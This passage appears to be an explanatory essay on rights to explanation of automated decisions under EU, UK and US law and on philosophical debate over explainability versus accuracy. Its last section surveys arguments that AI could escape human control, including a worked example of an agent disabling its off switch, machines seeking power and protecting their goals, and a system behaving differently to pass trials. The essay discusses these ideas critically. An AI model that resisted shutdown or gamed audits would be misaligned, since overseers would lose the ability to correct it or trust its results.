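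The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The authority examined incidents between 2018 and 2022 and found that Uber had wrongly left these decisions to software alone and had not told drivers enough about them. According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. If the fine stands, it will show that explanation has a limited role in the GDPR, because better information for drivers would have resolved only the second violation.

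### Credit law and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws do not use the word "solely". The Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any credit check that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Under Article 18(8), the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and have a person review the result. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone subscription does not count as credit.

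The other law, the AI Act of 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing and credit scoring. Most of these duties concern the organisations that build and use a system rather than the people it is used to judge. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the text of two examples, Articles 13 and 14. Article 13 requires the developer to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

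Only Article 86 of the AI Act gives the person affected a right to an explanation. The deployer must explain what role the AI system played in its procedure and what the main elements of the decision were (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

| Provision | What triggers it | Who benefits | What they get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A request about a decision by software alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | The person affected | The logic actually applied to her data, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | May 2018 |
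| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A request about a credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | The consumer | A clear explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing; a chance to respond; a human review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Supply of a high-risk system | The deployer | Instructions on purpose, accuracy and risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
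| AI Act, Article 14 | Supply of a high-risk system | The deployer's human overseers | A system that they can monitor, interpret, overrule and stop | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of most Annex III systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The person affected | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on the face of the text |

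Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. Radtke thinks that the CJEU's ruling leaves it little effect, except where people need to know what part the AI played. It may have more effect than that, because it covers a decision "on the basis of" a system's output. It should therefore help a job applicant whom a manager rejected after reading an AI system's ranking, whereas under the GDPR the employer could reply that the manager had made the decision. But the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, while a simple scoring formula may not count as AI and so may fall outside Article 86.

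The CJEU's reading of "meaningful" will probably carry over to Article 86. BEUC, the federation of consumer organisations, argues that it should, because the article uses the same word. Three of the lawyers who represented D&B, writing with a colleague on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, also expect courts to take the ruling into account.

### Did the EU postpone Article 86?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The start date for Annex III systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved to August 2028.

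The amendments did not postpone Article 86. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments change no article between 77 and 95. Article 86 therefore still applies from the Act's general starting date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that this remained 2 August 2026.

Even so, the right may not apply to any system yet, and the regulation does not settle the question. The right concerns "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk, Article 6, is in the part that the legislators postponed. A bank could argue that no system will legally be high-risk before December 2027. A rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to a list that already exists, and that the legislators would have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

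Another amendment exempts from the Act any high-risk system already in use when the postponed rules start, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. Read literally, the exemption covers Article 86, so a company that left an old hiring system unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under that article. How long such a system stayed exempt would then depend largely on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design.

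Enforcement is also patchy. Someone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. But when the Future of Privacy Forum checked in summer 2026, only five countries had fully confirmed their official contact points to the Commission, and three more had confirmed theirs provisionally.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may decide by software alone. The new text would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would weaken an argument people can now use against automatic refusals. The proposal is part of a second omnibus, which was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*), so the current Article 22 still applies. The consultancy usd expects an agreement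 in the first half of 2027.

### Britain and the United States

Britain has already gone further than this proposal. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but since February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 with a looser rule. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, whereas under the EU's rule they must first show that they may automate a decision at all. The British limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. Organisations must still tell people about automated decisions and let them respond, reach a human and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

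The United States has no general law of this kind, and the states are filling the gap in different ways. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 to software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance, even if a person makes the final decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the deployer has 30 days after a refusal to describe in plain language what role the software played, and the person refused can correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review.

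A description of the software's role may not explain the decision. An employer could truthfully say that a program ranked the applicants without saying why it ranked one of them last. How much more employers must say depends on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by the day the law takes effect. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can still be fixed. CK took her own case to court, but the Colorado law creates no new right for individuals to sue.

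The California privacy agency's rules apply more narrowly but require businesses to disclose more. From 1 January 2027, they cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. Consumers can ask about the system's logic and how the business used its output to decide about them, and in some cases they can opt out. The rules don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test resembles the European one for "solely" automated decisions and leaves similar room for argument about what the reviewer actually did.

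Since the 1970s, Americans who are denied credit have had a right to know why. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from this duty. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty does not depend on guidance, because it is in the Act and the regulation.

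An American in CK's position would probably get a notice under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the phone company had relied on a credit score, the notice would have to include the score, the name of the credit bureau and the main factors that lowered the score, usually no more than four. She would receive this without having to ask or go to court. But the notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot tell her the specific reasons for it. SCHUFA made much the same argument in Europe and lost its case.

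## The case for judging AI by results instead of explanations

European law entitles CK to know the logic behind her credit score whether or not the score accurately predicts who pays their phone bill. Some philosophers think this gets the priorities wrong. If a system makes fewer mistakes than the people or simpler tools it would replace, refusing to use it until somebody can explain it means accepting more mistakes. These philosophers welcome explanations but don't think they should be a condition of use.

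### Medicines that nobody could explain

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to argue for judging AI by its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They were right to prescribe these drugs because patients got better. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge stands. Medical theory is much less complete, and trusting it has hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that it did not.

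If a black box finds more tumours than a simpler model, a hospital that picks the simpler model because doctors can follow it will miss more tumours. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless somebody can show that patients gain enough in return. But he does not want hospitals to rely on a developer's accuracy figures, and he would allow a system only for the specific tasks on which researchers have tested it. Before doctors use it, a trial should compare it with usual care and measure patient outcomes, and auditors should keep checking it afterwards.

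London also argues that the mistake with the pneumonia model, which rated asthmatics as low risk, would have been to use it for a task on which nobody had tested it. Every patient's outcome in the data depended on treatment, so correcting the figure for asthma would fix the one fault doctors happened to notice and might leave many others. This is a good argument against relying on readable models to catch such faults. Still, the researchers found the problem by reading a rule, when in a trial they might have discovered it through patients' deaths.

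The argument is strongest for tasks like diagnosis, where the truth usually comes out later. It is weaker where a decision hides its own errors. A lender can measure

P(default | approved),

the share of approved applicants who fail to repay, but it cannot observe how many of the people it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly refuses thousands of reliable customers can therefore look excellent. The lender could find out by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, but a court could hardly run the same experiment with prisoners. Houston's teachers had a further problem, because no one had an agreed measure of good teaching against which to check their scores.

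### Accurate machines and the people who use them

London's premise is that outcomes are what matter. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, accepts this premise for the sake of argument and tries to show that it favours explanations.

Buijsman points out that in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the machine's accuracy alone may be a poor guide to the outcome. People often ignore machine advice when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with a program that was 86% accurate. He thinks good explanations would help people tell when to trust the machine. After a bad decision, explanations would also let the person affected challenge the reasoning and help developers find the cause. He concludes that anyone who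 cares about outcomes should want explanations.

The first step is right, and hospitals and banks should remember it when a vendor quotes an accuracy figure. But it supports testing people and machines together, which London's trials would do. Whether explanations improve the results is a separate question. Buijsman concedes that common kinds, such as counterfactuals and lists of influential factors, have shown little or no benefit in experiments. He replies that they did not give people real understanding, since participants were no better at predicting what the system would do. He also cites a few studies in which explanations designed for a particular task helped. He may be right, but if an explanation that fails to help does not count as a real one, it is hard to see what evidence could prove him wrong.

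The step about correcting mistakes is stronger. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess why. The causes of most faults are less obvious, and a developer who doesn't know the cause can do little except retrain the system and hope that fixes it. Even so, Buijsman accepts that if a black box gets better results despite these difficulties, the outcome-based argument against it fails.

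He ends up demanding only that somebody be able to explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the AI. He gives three examples. A health insurer lets software pay the claims it scores highly, and an employee judges all the others without AI advice, so a person can explain every rejection. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system, instead of two radiologists, read the scans independently, and women had further tests if either raised a concern. This saved work and improved detection. A tool for sepsis suggests which tests to run and leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can justify it with the test results.

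This is good advice for any organisation that can divide its work this way. It is less useful to a lender that cannot decide without the score, or to the maker of a driverless car, which has to act before a person could. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate in medicine, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

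### People are black boxes too

A loan officer who turns somebody down can give reasons, but they may not be the real ones. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) quote a researcher who thinks much depends on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant. People often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards without realising it. Judges do this too, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. Yet in 2018 a House of Lords committee wanted to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation", a standard that, if taken literally, few judges could meet.

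Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they object to demanding more of a machine than of a person when the stakes are the same. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, people accept that reason without asking what her neurons were doing. They think reasons of this kind should usually be enough from software too. For example, an insurer might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

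People seem to have a double standard. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes, think people worry less about human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people are as opaque as machines but thinks human opacity is safer. Human minds work in broadly similar ways, and we know from long experience what to expect from them. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. A driver may be unable to say how he recognises a traffic light, but he will not mistake the moon for one and brake. Human prejudice is also fairly predictable, whereas software might discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for, and a plausible reason could hide the discrimination.

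Hill is right that we can learn little about machines from people's track record. This is a good reason to test machines more widely than people and to distrust explanations that merely sound human, but it does not show that a thoroughly tested system also needs an explanation. The double-standard argument therefore works best for routine decisions that software takes over from officials, where their decisions can be compared on the same cases. It gives little reason to trust a new kind of system in conditions its testers could not foresee.

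### Testing for fairness directly

In a 2020 paper that Buijsman summarises, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people can get most of what they want from explanations by other means. If they want grounds for believing an output, a good record of reliability provides them, just as people can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. If they want to prevent discrimination, they can look at the results. An auditor can compare

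P(refused | group A) with P(refused | group B)

and investigate a large gap without opening the model. Reading the model might not reveal the gap anyway, because a harmless-looking item such as a postcode can stand in for race.

Auditors still have to decide what counts as fair, such as equal refusal rates or equal error rates. Zerilli and colleagues point out that common definitions of fairness conflict, so a system generally cannot satisfy all of them. An explanation of the system's decisions would not settle which definition to use either.

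Krishnan's argument is convincing for regulators and developers, who care about patterns, but much less so for individuals. If tests show that 3% of refusals are mistaken, a rejected applicant still doesn't know whether hers is one of them, and the program's good average performance doesn't help a teacher whose score contains a clerical error. Krishnan also suggests that people can combine their own judgement with a machine's if they know which features it considered. Buijsman doubts this, because showing people the important features has not helped them much in experiments.

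Testing and explanation can also support each other. Newman, writing for Brookings, argues that understanding how a biased model reached its result will create little trust without independent audits and better liability rules.

### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has a different reason for wanting to rely less on explanations of black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. A post-hoc explanation that always matched a black box would make the black box unnecessary, and any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* partly answers her by arguing that even approximate explanations can help doctors use a tool more accurately and justify what they do with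 it.

London's objection would apply fully to Rudin's proposal if readable models were always less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues say that deep networks tend to outperform more traditional methods, but Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022, including one on public policy and one on fraud detection, that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. Caruana's readable pneumonia model was also competitive in accuracy, though plain logistic regression was not.

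Whether a short, readable formula works well also depends on the type of data. Items in a credit file, such as income and late payments, mean something by themselves, so a short formula can use them well. A single pixel in a scan means almost nothing, and nobody can write a short list of rules about pixels that finds tumours reliably. Rudin's proposal therefore suits credit, parole and welfare decisions better than scans or chatbots. Where a readable model is just as accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer a black box. There is also little reason to settle for the standard of transparency that people meet, because a short formula can be far more transparent than a loan officer.

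### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

An applicant may know exactly how a formula produced her score and still not know whether the bank was entitled to refuse her. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification, and that banks should not just pass on technical output written for engineers.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a 55-year-old woman. In Górski's examples of technical explanations, software might report that her age contributed 40% towards the refusal, or that she would have got the loan if she were 50 or younger, but she can't change her age. A justification would set out the facts of her case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and show how they lead to the refusal. The bank might write that she earns €2,400 a month, that rent and existing debts take €1,900, and that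 its rules do not allow a new loan costing €600 a month because she could not pay it from what is left. She could reply that she paid off one of those debts in March.

The second letter is more useful to her, but the bank could send it even if the model had refused her because of her age. The technical explanation might reveal this. Her age being the reason would matter legally, because the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances.

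Górski compares the bank to a judge. Nobody expects a judge to describe the firing of their neurons, and the stated reasons have to support the judgment. This constrains the bank, because a refusal would fail if the facts in the letter did not support it. But a bank could have an acceptable reason for every refusal and still approve younger people with the same finances. Detecting that would require a faithful technical account or a comparison of many decisions. A justification alone would also not satisfy the CJEU's ruling for CK, which requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied. The applicant should get the justification, and a regulator should be able to check it against the model.

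Górski suggests that language models could help write such justifications, but warns that they can present false information as fact. That risk is serious here, because a program that can write a persuasive case for any refusal would make bad refusals harder to spot. His proposal suits decisions that must follow legal rules, such as those about credit, tax and benefits, but offers little to a radiologist who needs to know whether a shadow is a tumour.

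### What people choose when they cannot have both

Surveys suggest that the public wants explanations but will give some of them up for accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated the importance of being able to understand various AI systems at an average of 3.70 and 3.68, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce.

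The researchers then had 1,344 Americans choose between accuracy and explainability, using a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable AI at one end and a completely explainable but "not at all accurate" one at the other. The participants set it for five decisions, such as who should get a vaccine or a job. On average they leaned towards accuracy by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and slightly more when the stakes were high. This preference is small, considering that an AI with no accuracy would be worthless however well anyone could explain it. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of avoiding mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

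*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries that had more time to think. Each had 18 members and met for five days in February 2019, one in Manchester and the other in Coventry. The jurors heard from expert witnesses and discussed four uses of AI. For each use, they voted for one of three imaginary systems, of which the more accurate were less explainable.

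| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a stroke patient mainly needed a correct diagnosis, and noted that patients seldom ask how doctors reached it. In recruitment, they thought there was no single best person for a job, so accuracy mattered less to them, and they thought an explanation could help a rejected candidate do better next time. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to be given reasons they could discuss and learn from.

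The medical votes are lopsided enough to be hard to dismiss, even with only 36 jurors. The contrast with the other uses is less certain because the witnesses differed. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them.

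The jury results also qualify the finding that people lean further towards accuracy when more is at stake. Only 8 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system for the criminal case, where the stakes are very high. Nussberger and colleagues did not include criminal justice in their slider studies, but when they asked about explanations alone, parole was among the uses where people cared most about them. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should consider setting different rules for different fields. They also note that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, in which case nobody has to choose between accuracy and explanation.

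## The case that machines could escape human control

Judging AI by its results works only if somebody can withdraw a system that performs badly. If a trial shows that a diagnostic tool misses tumours, the hospital can stop using it. But since the early days of computing, some mathematicians and philosophers have argued that people may one day build machines they cannot withdraw.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the possibility of machines escaping human control in two talks in 1951. He told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in a novel by Samuel Butler. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the other talk, a radio broadcast. In it Turing said that people should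 feel greatly humbled even if they could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he did not say why that method might fail.

### Correction that comes too late

Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) uses checkers programs to dispute a claim he often heard, that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and so must always remain subject to them. Such a program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility. It then reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that had ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the factors but, as with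 a trained model today, not the final weights.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built. His worry was that they would understand it too late, so that their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". His argument amounts to a condition for staying in control:

time to notice + time to understand + time to intervene < time until the harm is irreversible

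The faster a machine acts, the less time people have to stop it before it does harm, and they need more of that time if the machine is hard to understand. Control therefore depends on understanding, even when the off switch works perfectly. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Robert Morris had the opposite problem with his worm. He understood the program but could not reach the machines it was running on.

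A machine could escape human control without being cleverer than people or hostile to them. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country.

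The obvious answer is to slow the machine down, for instance by having a person approve every irreversible step. That works for a tool that reads head scans, because the radiologist has to act anyway. A trading program or a software agent loses more from the delay, since speed is much of the reason for using one. Wiener's argument is the least speculative in this debate, but it explains how people could lose control of one dangerous process, not of machines in general.

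### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing to break German codes, added a reason people might have little time to prepare. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* credits him with first pointing out, in 1965, what might happen when machines start to improve their own intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

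How fast this would go depends on how long each generation takes. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. The total time is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years,

however many generations there are. If every generation takes a year, people can study each machine before the next one arrives. Good did not show which of these is more likely, and many researchers doubt that improvement would be so rapid.

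I. J. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso is odd because people would rely on the machine for advice about restraining it. They could trust the advice only if they could check it or already had good reason to trust the machine. Yet the abstract of Good's article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

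### Why a chess robot might resist the off switch

Neither Wiener nor Good explained why a machine would interfere with someone trying to stop it. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an explanation in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). A system that pursues a goal will usually fail to achieve it if someone switches the system off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal. Researchers call a goal that is useful in this way an instrumental goal.

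Suppose an agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score on a task worth 10 points. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. It can prevent this, but doing so lowers its score by 0.5 points.

leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 10 = 9

disable the switch: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5

The agent disables the switch, although nobody gave it a fear of death and it gets no points for surviving. In general, disabling the switch pays when

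probability of shutdown × value of the task > cost of preventing shutdown.

If the agent loses 2 points for prevention, it does better to leave the switch alone, because 8 is less than 9. Designers can therefore change the outcome by making the switch hard to reach or deducting points for tampering. Omohundro allowed for this when he described such tendencies as present "unless explicitly counteracted". But he doubted that barriers would hold for long, since a capable system would treat them as more problems to solve. And a penalty for tampering works only if it covers the method the agent finds.

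Designers could instead award the agent 10 points whenever someone shuts it down. It would then have no reason to disable the switch, but it could earn the points by switching itself off immediately and doing no work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier research on this approach, which at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that a powerful enough chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful. He also expected such systems to protect their goals. An agent that loves books, for example, has a reason to stop anyone from changing it into one that burns them, because it would then work against everything it had been trying to do. This is a further problem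 for overseers, who may want to correct a machine without switching it off for good.

The best-known form of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defended two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. The second is that agents with very different final goals will often have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, including survival, stable goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked calling these intermediate goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge, whereas most people have good reasons to file tax returns without feeling any urge to do so.

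A machine that only calculates digits of pi could still benefit from more computers, and people might be in its way. A modest goal may not prevent this. If the goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, the machine could keep acquiring resources to check its count, provided that checking didn't interfere with anything else it valued. Bostrom added qualifications that people often leave out when they repeat the argument. Pursuing resources might not be worthwhile for a system that has no easy way to gain them, or that has rivals as powerful as itself.

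He also pointed out that a machine might cooperate only as long as cooperation gave it more digits of pi. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Alex John London, wants to rely on trials and audits. A trial can show how a drug affects patients because the drug does not act differently to pass the trial, but an agent with something to gain from passing might.

### A machine with a reason to defer

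Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, working with the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley, looked for a robot design that would not interfere with its own off switch. In their off-switch game, the robot's goal is to do what a human values, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to stop it.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. The human knows which value is correct and stops the action if it is −20.

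act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

switch itself off: 0

defer to the human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth twice as much as acting, because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

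The result depends on the robot being uncertain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both yield 10. Any chance that the human will stop it by mistake then makes acting better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the danger as a robot that knows the human is irrational and is too certain about what the human wants.

The human must also be competent. Suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

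0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e,

which is more than 4 only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. However, a machine that could correctly disregard a toddler might also disregard an adult whom it wrongly judged to be incompetent. The argument therefore needs the machine to be a good judge of people, as well as humble about its goals.

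Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then get little done. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal, but a real machine might have other sources. It could disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking. In the example, a robot that would lose more than 4 points by waiting for an answer should go ahead without one.

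### When the human knows less than the machine

The human in this game knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good, but someone supervising a capable agent would often know less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human and the robot each know something the other does not.

In one of their examples, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two versions its code for the job suits. All four combinations are equally likely. The numbers are what running the code is worth to both of them, and not running it is worth 0.

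| Her computer | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So an assistant that perfectly shares her interests, and knows that she is rational, should still sometimes act without asking her.

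This is much less alarming than the chess robot, because the human gains from it on average, but it bears directly on the demand for explanations. Garber and colleagues proved that if the human knows everything the machine knows, or the machine can communicate everything it has observed, the machine loses nothing by always deferring to her. Short of that, telling the human more or letting the machine send a limited message never lowers the best payoff the two can achieve, but it can make the best policy one in which the machine defers less often. A short summary of what an agent knows may therefore be useful to overseers without giving the agent more reason to defer to them.

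### Do most goals favour staying switched on?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most goals give a machine reason to gain power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove it. They used a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)].

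V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over many possible reward functions, each representing a different goal. Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of ½. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of ⅔, because the larger of two random numbers is ⅔ on average.

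Their main results concern agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run. Suppose such an agent can end up shut down or in any of three other permanent states, and that these four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 possible orders, so in the other 18 the agent's best policy is to avoid it. With 999 other outcomes, shutdown would come first in only one order in a thousand. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this pattern. In their Pac-Man example, the best policy avoids an immediate death for most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, even though most of these rewards look nothing like the real scoring.

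"Most" here refers to a count of possible reward functions, which developers do not pick at random. The theorems also cover only perfectly optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expected their conclusions to apply more widely, but they only conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They had no formal account of when seeking power, as they defined it, takes power from others.

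The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks arguments of this type often rest on a confusion between whether something is useful to have and whether it is wise to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because trying would take time and probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring somebody milk as soon as possible would waste time by first acquiring a fortune.

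In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with goals drawn at random from all possible goals. If she makes a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the rational one, even if only one would keep her running. When she has more options or makes a series of decisions, Gallow finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, keep her goals unchanged, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

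The bias towards more choices resembles Turner's result, but it may not lead to power. An act that keeps options open is more likely because more plans begin with it, but those plans are less likely because they leave more to chance. Gallow has "no idea" which effect would be stronger in a particular case. He also objects that formal studies such as Turner's often describe outcomes without recording how the agent reached them. For example, an agent calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to fight humanity.

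Other philosophers question further steps in the argument. Gallow agrees with Bostrom that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs to say what it means for an act to "promote" a goal.

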